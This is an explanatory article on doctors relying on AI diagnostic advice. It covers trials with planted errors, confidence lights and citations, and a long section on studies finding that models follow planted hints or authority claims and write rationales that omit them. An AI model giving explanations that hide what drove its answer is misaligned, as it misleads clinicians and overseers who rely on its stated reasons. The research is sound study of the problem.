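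Doctors can also increase the overlap between their diagnoses and the AI's by sharing theirs before asking for its opinion. Bihorac reports an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges between physicians and an AI, from a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of exchanges when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first.

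Both readings of the trial are therefore partly right. It gives good evidence that wrong recommendations lower the scores of doctors with AI training, even when the doctors can choose whether to read them, but little evidence about whether the doctors were wrong to trust the model or whether a human adviser would have misled them less.

### Does experience protect doctors?

The best figures on how often doctors at different levels of experience notice errors come from mammograms, not from chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and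 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Like the trial in Pakistan, this comparison is between wrong and right advice and includes no unaided readings.

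*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is hard to check independently. The difficulty of checking may explain part of the effect of experience, since senior doctors can check more of an answer from memory. They may lose some of that protection with diseases outside their specialty.

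Doctors who know that chatbots make mistakes still seem to be at risk of being swayed by them. Most of the German trainee general practitioners interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* had found invented references, contradictions or false statements in a chatbot's answers. Yet three described cases in which the output had come close to strongly influencing them, and some thought younger doctors were more at risk.

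Doctors may also be slow to learn from an AI tool's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as either very or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive. Even so, according to the paper's title, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". Feedback in ordinary practice is usually slower and less clear than in this experiment.

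### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to make doctors warier of the advice most likely to be wrong. Their follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. This time, every doctor received three recommendations with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

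The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9), or about one and a half marks per case on a 19-point rubric. The true benefit could be almost nothing, or nearly as large as the loss the planted errors caused in the earlier trial. No group in the follow-up received only sound advice, so it is unclear how much harm the errors still did. The doctors also received the accuracy figure and the lights together, so their separate effects are unknown.

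The colour of each light depends on how confident three models are, on average, in the recommendation. The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists the planned raters as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 itself. Red means their average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange means it is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green means all three are 100% confident.

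In this invented example, ChatGPT's test accuracy is 80%.

| Recommendation | Confidence of the three raters | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error: ALS despite myasthenia antibodies | 30%, 20%, 10% | 20% | Red |
| Error that one rater firmly rejects | 95%, 95%, 40% | 77% | Red |
| Error that one rater doubts | 95%, 95%, 60% | 83% | Orange |
| Error that all three share | 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange |

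This system is well suited to catching planted errors. Because the researchers inserted them, no rater had to reject a conclusion it would have reached itself, and even GPT-5.1 could reject an altered version of its own recommendation. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own unaltered answer. The other two raters would read the same notes, so if a triage nurse had written "panic attack" for a patient with a clot in the lung, all three might accept that diagnosis. The doctor would then see an orange light, which signals that the recommendation is safer than ChatGPT's average.

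Lights that mark too few errors red can leave a doctor worse off than no lights. Suppose a doctor without lights catches 5 of every 10 errors. With lights, the doctor catches 80% of the errors marked red but only 30% of those marked orange, because orange is reassuring. If the raters mark nine of the ten errors red, the doctor catches 7.5 on average. If they mark only one red, the doctor catches 3.5. On these assumptions, the lights help only when the raters mark more than 40% of the errors red. In the trial, the lights helped with planted errors, and the raters probably marked a high share of those red. The trial can't show what share they would mark red among errors that GPT-5.1 makes by itself.

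The accuracy figure doesn't have this weakness, because it is the same warning on every recommendation, but that also means it doesn't show the doctor which one to doubt. Setting the colour by the lowest of the three ratings would turn the error that one rater scored low from orange to red. It would also put more red lights on sound advice, and a doctor who sees too many of those may stop paying attention to them. Neither change helps when all three raters make the same mistake. The doctor then needs information that none of the models has, such as a new test or another look at the patient.

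## Are a model's written reasons the reasons behind its answer?

A chatbot usually gives reasons along with its diagnosis, and a doctor can check them for mistakes. But these written reasons, called a rationale, can be medically sound without describing what produced the diagnosis. A doctor who checks every statement may find nothing wrong and still miss the cause of an error.

### Four properties of a rationale

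A rationale is medically correct if its facts and inferences are sound, and plausible if it convinces the reader. It is backed by a source if a real document supports its claims. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a faithful explanation has to include all the important causes and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but need not describe every calculation inside the model. A rationale can therefore be unfaithful because it leaves out something that decided the answer or cites a finding that made no difference.

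In an invented case, a woman comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, a racing heart and tingling fingers. She has a clot in her lung, and a knee operation ten days earlier had raised her risk of one. The triage nurse has written "panic attack" in her notes. The table shows three rationales a chatbot might give.

| Rationale | Correct? | Plausible? | Backed by a source? | Faithful? |
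|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Panic attack: breathlessness, tingling, and a normal oxygen level, which rules out a clot", with a link to a guideline on panic attacks. Without the nurse's note, the chatbot would have answered "clot". | No | Yes | In part | No |
| "Panic attack, because the triage note gives that diagnosis." | No | No | Only by the note | Yes |
| "Clot in the lung: recent surgery, sudden breathlessness, racing heart." The doctor had typed "I'm worried about a clot", and without those words the chatbot would have answered "panic attack". | Yes | Yes | No | No |

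The guideline in the top row may be real and may list breathlessness and tingling, but that doesn't show that this woman is having a panic attack. A normal oxygen level doesn't rule out a clot either. The rationale in the middle row is poor medicine, but a doctor reading it would know exactly what to question. The chatbot is right in the bottom row, but its agreement adds little because the doctor's own worry produced it.

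*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that faithfulness should be scored separately, because a model's stated reasons may have played no part in producing its answer, even when the answer is right and thorough. GPT-4's 92% on the structured-reflection rubric therefore shows that it wrote good reasons, but not whether they led to its diagnoses.

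A model sometimes gives the right diagnosis but explains it poorly. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological disease that most participants working on the case had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence.

### Planting a cue

Reading a rationale can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers change something and see what happens to the answer. The usual test has four steps:

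1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "an expert thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how many of those rationales mention the cue.

If the cue changes 40 out of 100 answers and 10 of those 40 rationales mention it, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 questions are excluded because the cue didn't change their answers, so it wasn't a reason for them.

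Miles Turpin and colleagues reported an early test of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

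In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Training that rewarded right answers raised the rates only modestly, and the improvement then levelled off. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the unfaithful reasoning in Chen's study was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed rationale is not a sign of faithfulness.

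Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 39.7% of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across the models, the reasoning mentioned the user's opinion 53.9% of the time when that had changed the answer, but an appeal to consistency only 35.5%. Doctors can give both kinds of hint unintentionally, by stating a suspicion or by asking again in a chat where the model has already answered.

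The percentages depend on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst of the 12 models is far larger, but a ten-point difference between two studies could come from the classification method alone.

### Reasoning that the doctor doesn't see

Most of those rates come from the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. A doctor using a commercial chatbot usually reads only the final answer, because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full chain (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*).

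A model's final answer is much less likely to mention a hint than its chain of thought is. In a keyword count by Young, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of them, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in about 32%. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have found the hint in about a third of the cases.

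A high faithfulness rate for a model's chain of thought may therefore tell a doctor little about the text on the screen.

### Altering the reasoning or the evidence

A planted cue shows whether a rationale leaves something out. To test whether the stated reasons affected the answer, researchers can edit the reasoning and let the model finish from there. Suppose a chatbot has written that the woman's operation makes a clot likely. A researcher changes that sentence to "she has had no recent surgery" and has the model continue. If it still answers "clot", the operation may not have influenced the answer.

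In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded sentences, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. Such results can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers had deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model could have ignored that step, or it could have had another way to reach the same answer. Editing a chain may also change the answer simply because the text no longer resembles the model's own writing.

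In two studies of medical questions, researchers deleted evidence from the question instead of editing the reasoning. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote up to five reasons and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers then blacked out one of these phrases at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

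Deleting a phrase slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 initially had only about eight wrong answers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 exam questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts it said its answer relied on. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time, and the answer changed in only 23.3% of cases.

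One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22. Its reasons included the unusual features of the face and mouth. When the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate from the question, the answer stayed the same. When they removed the heart defect, the model switched to a sign of blocked bowel. A doctor reading the original rationale would have thought that the facial features and the heart defect had both influenced the answer.

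Deletion tests can't distinguish a reason the model didn't use from one that other evidence made unnecessary, so these low percentages don't prove that the rationales were unfaithful. A doctor who cites five findings for appendicitis would usually make the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, but each finding would still be a real reason.

Answers can also change when nothing is deleted. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, so some of the 23.3% may be chance. Chance could also explain the result in the paper's title. Removing a concept changed wrong answers 39.8% of the time and right answers only 21.2% of the time, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models reach some right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But an unsure model would show the same pattern, because it would be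 wrong more often and change its answer more easily.

### Planted cues in medical questions

Planted cues give clearer evidence because they are irrelevant by design and researchers know when one changed the answer. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of misleading cue to 1,804 medical questions and tested seven models. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the cue in roughly 20% to 30% of the cases measured, compared with up to 84% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. When the cue was the model's own earlier response, the average rate fell below 10%.

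Afolabi and colleagues used a blunter cue, a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer on 74% of the questions, Claude 4.1 Opus on 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85%. Their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The count relied on a keyword search, which may have missed subtle mentions.

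A model trained to follow instructions can be expected to accept a line that claims to give the right answer, as a student might if the line were printed on the exam paper. The problem for a reader is that the explanation then argues for B as if the hint were not there. Claude was more open than the other models but no more accurate, since it followed the wrong hint about as often as they did.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin's cue, which had little effect on the models. They gave the models three example questions whose right answer was always B, and the models then wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Newer models may be less susceptible to this cue, or three examples may have been too few to establish the pattern.

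Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the largest experiment on medical questions, testing GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and two open models, the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a bare assertion that a particular wrong option was correct or an invented clinical claim in favour of the same option. In the table, "mentioned" is the share of final answers that referred to the added sentence, whether the model accepted or rejected it, measured on a subset of 1,153 questions.

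| Model | Assertion: chose the wrong option | Assertion: mentioned | Invented claim: chose the wrong option | Invented claim: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 73% | 27% | 63% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 7% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 13% | 21% | 48% |

All three models followed a bare assertion more often than invented evidence, and mentioned it less often. On the subset, 87% of GPT-5.4's final answers didn't mention the assertion, and 61% of those chose the option it named. GPT-5.4 therefore gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion on about 53 of every 100 questions. With invented evidence, 52% of its final answers didn't mention the evidence, and 2% of those chose the planted answer, which is about 1 of every 100 questions.

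False findings that misled GPT-5.4 nearly always appeared in its answer, where a doctor could compare them with the chart, but opinions that misled it usually did not.

The effect also depended on the supposed source of the sentence. A bare assertion moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, 53 points when it had no stated source, and only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that hospital records contain misleading statements of this kind, because staff sometimes copy a wrong diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads like established history. The exam questions are a more controlled test than a real record, since the sentence always came last, straight after the answer options.

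The doctor can also be the source of a model's answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers recorded a model's diagnosis, showed it a clinician's argument for a diagnosis, and checked whether the model changed its own to agree. The clinicians' input moved the model toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. This fits the Stanford and Microsoft exchanges in which the AI repeated physicians' diagnoses far more often after it had seen them.

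A patient's characteristics can influence an answer in the same hidden way. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example about hiring. When asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When only the candidates' genders were swapped, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

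In their full method, another LLM lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed at a time. The researchers measure how much each change shifts the model's answers and compare that with how often its explanations cite the fact. If the explanations are faithful, the model should cite a fact more often the more that fact affects its answers. On medical questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

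### Does it matter to a doctor?

Some researchers think an unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a doctor can check it against the chart. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached the answer, but it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. The altered ALS recommendation from the trial in Pakistan also supports this view, since a doctor who looked for the test it cited could have rejected the recommendation without knowing how it was produced.

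But a doctor can only check the reasons the chatbot gives. Suppose it diagnoses a panic attack in the woman with the clot, and cites only her breathlessness, racing heart and tingling fingers. All three findings are real, so the doctor has nothing to correct. If the rationale had mentioned the triage note suggesting a panic attack, the doctor could have asked the nurse why she wrote it. Without that, the doctor seems to have two independent opinions, when the chatbot has only repeated the nurse's.

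Whether the omission does harm depends largely on what else is in the chart. The woman's chart records her operation, so a doctor who asks which findings the rationale leaves out can discover it without knowing what influenced the chatbot. If she had never had the operation, her symptoms would fit both diagnoses about equally well. The doctor would then be relying on the chatbot's judgement of which was likelier, and would need to know that two words from the nurse had determined that judgement.

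Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether another model, GPT-4.1 mini, could recognise an influenced answer from its text without seeing the planted sentence or the correct answer. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught at most 32% of the influenced ones from the final answer alone. When it read gpt-oss-120b's full chain of thought, it caught 78%, though the researchers had written its instructions using the same data. A doctor knows more medicine than GPT-4.1 mini and would be looking for a wrong diagnosis, not for signs of influence, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a doctor would notice. They suggest that the text a doctor normally sees contains few traces of the planted sentence.

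Cue tests may overstate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, for instance by giving some findings more weight. Linzmayer and Elhadad found evidence of this in R1-14B. They took 40 chains of thought that had led to the planted answer without mentioning the cue, cut each one off at various points, and attached the beginning to the same question without the cue. The more of the chain the model received, the more strongly it tended towards the planted answer. That answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the chain when the cue was invented evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer in those cases, but a doctor reading it could not have learned that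 it began with someone else's opinion.

The omission matters more to a hospital that is choosing or auditing a chatbot. A doctor sees one patient at a time and cannot know what the chatbot would have answered if that patient had been a man, or older. The hospital can find out by changing the detail and asking again, as Matton and colleagues did, but not by reading the rationales. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical papers on chain-of-thought models depended on the assumption that a model's written reasoning shows how it works.

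People's explanations of their own judgements can be unfaithful too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues found something similar with answer B. A doctor influenced by a triage note may sincerely cite only the patient's symptoms.

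Barez and colleagues accept the comparison but still think models should meet a higher standard. In critical settings, people can check what a person says against documents and other evidence, but they often use a model's reasoning without doing so. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to leave its real objectives out of its written reasoning. And researchers may examine a model's internal workings, which nobody may do to a colleague. This gives developers a reason to aim for faithful rationales, but it doesn't help a doctor during a consultation.

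A doctor can, however, run a small version of the cue test. The emergency doctor could open a new chat and paste in the woman's case without the nurse's diagnosis or any suspicion of their own. If the answer changes from "panic attack" to "clot", the deleted words probably mattered. Asking two or three times would help, because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary.

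## Do written reasons and citations help a doctor check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it makes the recommendation easier to verify. They think it matters less whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer when someone has a single decision to make.

Their main example is a maze. A program reports that a path runs from the entrance to the exit. With only that answer, a person must either solve the maze or trust the program. If the program also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the good answers and redo only the bad ones, so they may do better than either they or the program would alone, even if the program is often wrong. But a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way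 through.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 tasks from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. These were trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In the other 24, the explanation never clearly produced that result. People and the AI together did better than either alone in three of them, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

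Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, which makes the split less convincing. Only one of the 29 tasks, the treatment of sepsis, came from medicine.

### What a doctor can check in a rationale

A diagnosis is harder to verify than a path through a maze, because it means that one disease fits the patient better than the others do. Fok and Weld describe a variation on the maze task with the same difficulty, in which the program has to name the nearest of three exits. If it draws a path to the exit it names, a person can confirm that the path is valid but not that the exit is the nearest. They predict, without having tested it, that people would need to see the best path to each exit.

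In an invented case, a 64-year-old man comes to the emergency department with sudden pain in his left side and back. He has a leaking aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, but a chatbot diagnoses a kidney stone and gives four reasons.

| Statement in the rationale | Where the doctor can check it | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|---|
| "His urine contains blood." | The laboratory result | True, but a leaking aneurysm can also cause this |
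| "The examination found no pulsing lump in his abdomen." | The examination note | Nobody recorded an examination of the abdomen |
| "Without such a lump, an aneurysm is very unlikely." | A reference work | False, because doctors often cannot feel an aneurysm |
| "Overall, a stone fits best." | No document | Only a scan would settle it |

The doctor can look up the urine result and the examination note in seconds, and the claim about aneurysms in a few minutes. But the diagnosis depends on the last statement, which the doctor cannot verify by reading. An ultrasound of the artery would let the doctor check the diagnosis directly.

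A citation can settle some questions completely. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that names Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives it. A doctor who asks for the maximum dose of a drug can check the answer in the same way. In another example, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the passages of praise that led it to do so. The passages are real, but the review ends in disappointment. Similarly, a chatbot that lists only the findings in favour of a kidney stone can be wrong about the diagnosis even if every finding is accurate.

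Checking an answer also depends on what the reader knows, so a doctor has trouble checking a diagnosis of an unfamiliar disease.

### Citations and changes of mind

Chanda and colleagues tested how doctors use citations. Their system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passed the ten most relevant passages to Llama-4 Scout, which chose an answer and listed the passages it had used. Doctors saw the answer and up to five of these passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They saw no written reasons for the answer, so the study covers only citations.

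Each of the 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then again after marking each of CORA's passages as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer. The researchers asked them to judge the passages regardless of whether the answer seemed right, and not to look anything up. They hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the sources' reputations wouldn't influence the doctors. They expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

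The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736 decisions) to 82.6% (608). They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

Both reliance rates come from these decisions. In the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 110 times, which gives a RAIR of 64.3%. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times, which gives an RSR of 64.6%. Doctors abandoned the right answer in the other 17. They must have abandoned the remaining six of the 23 when CORA agreed with them, perhaps because a passage confused them.

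By the same counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), including 473 that doctors had got right and 171 that they had got wrong. Doctors using CORA scored about five points lower than CORA alone. Doctors also scored below the chatbot they were using in most of the trials of chatbots without citations.

The counts suggest that a second look at the question produced little of the improvement, though this design can't separate its effect from that of CORA's help. All 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly. In the 44 decisions where the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no doctor found the right answer on the second attempt. But those questions were probably hard, and CORA was pointing to a wrong option.

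Doctors changed their minds far more often when they thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Doctor right at the end | 101 of 144 (70%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
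| Right if the doctor had always taken CORA's answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the second row, where doctors gave up 15 of 23 right answers after judging a passage supportive. A passage can be accurate and on the right topic without supporting the answer for a particular patient. Suppose a question asks how to treat rosacea, a facial rash, in a pregnant woman. The system chooses doxycycline and cites an accurate guideline passage showing that it works for rosacea, but doctors avoid this drug in pregnancy. A doctor who had chosen a safer cream might see the disease and the drug in the passage and switch to doxycycline.

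The doctors' ratings of the passages still helped predict whether CORA's answer was right. Three doctors rated the passages for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought that a passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. By those percentages, CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and most of the raters had judged a passage supportive in 11 of those, so checking the citations would have raised doubts about only around half of the errors.

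Fok and Weld might not fault the doctors who gave up those 15 answers. They prefer to judge reliance by whether people followed the party more likely to be right, rather than by how each case turned out, since a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has bad luck did not choose badly. When a passage looked supportive and only the doctor or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions, so switching was usually a good bet. The bottom row of the table suggests that doctors were, if anything, too reluctant to switch. Even without a supportive passage, where their RSR of 92% looks nearly perfect, they would have got more of these questions right by always taking CORA's answer. But always deferring would have lost them all 48 of the answers that they alone had right.

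The study cannot show that citations caused the changes of mind, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors who found the answer convincing and had already begun to change their minds may have rated its passages generously despite the instructions. Some questions may also have had a wrong option so close to the right one that passages seemed to support the wrong one and doctors were unsure from the start.

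The most striking comparison is based on few decisions. One group has only 23, so one doctor acting differently would change its result by more than four percentage points. The 95% intervals for resistance are 17% to 53% with a supportive passage and 79% to 100% without one. They don't overlap, so some difference is likely, but its size is uncertain.

The answers were also easier to check than a patient's diagnosis would be. CORA always chose from the printed options, and the study used only questions for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient. These made up fewer than half of the original collection. The doctors had to read every passage to rate it, whereas a busy doctor may not open a link at all. The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers, but it makes more mistakes than the strongest models. On the same question bank, GPT-5 answered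 93.0% correctly with CORA's retrieval.

An experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite gives better evidence that citations themselves raise trust. People reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when these came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. The participants were not experts, and the researchers measured their reported trust, not their decisions.

The search that finds sources to cite can also improve the answer, which may help a doctor who never reads the sources. On questions that Chanda and colleagues made from case reports too recent to be in any of the models' training data, retrieving sources raised Llama 4's accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%.

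### Written reasons, heat maps and boxes

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had three experienced doctors judge diagnoses with and without an LLM's explanation of how each diagnosis fitted the patient's complaints. The explanations significantly raised the doctors' agreement with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. This helps only if agreement rises more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, and testing that requires an experiment that includes both.

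In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested AI explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 images, and an AI system suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced the system, and 20 with both text and map. A model trained on hospital radiology reports wrote the text, so it reads like a radiologist's note rather than a chatbot's reply.

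Three radiologists rated, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was factually correct. A wrong suggestion can have a largely correct explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, with an explanation the radiologists rated highly, and participants who saw it tended to agree. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and explained it badly, which helped participants notice the mistake.

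Kayser and colleagues found that average accuracy was about the same whether participants saw no explanation, text, a heat map or both, but differences appeared when they separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When a wrong suggestion came with one of the more accurate explanations, text made participants about 10% more likely to agree than no explanation did. When the system was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text did 6.6 points better than those with a heat map. Text seems to have made people agree more, whatever its quality.

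Participants did best with text and a map together when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. They were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, possibly because the map let them look at the place the text described. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the advice, the combination lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points compared with no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. Someone reading an X-ray can't know whether the two match. To get the benefit, a hospital would need a system that reliably gives good explanations for right answers and poor ones for wrong answers.

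Participants rated the text explanations as the most useful. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that asked its doctors which format they wanted could therefore end up with the one that most encourages over-reliance.

Doctors may not check a mark on an image, even though it is easy to check. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment on chest X-rays in which marked images made doctors agree faster with advice, whether it was right or wrong. It ran from April to September 2022 with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI tool. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box drawn around the abnormality, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested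 disease next to the patient's.

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box on the image | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Typical example | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box on the image | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical example | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Doctors with boxes also spent less time on the advice, which suggests the boxes didn't prompt them to look harder. All the doctors received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with the advice alone. The results do show a gap in the argument about verification, since an explanation that makes checking quick may also make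 it seem unnecessary.

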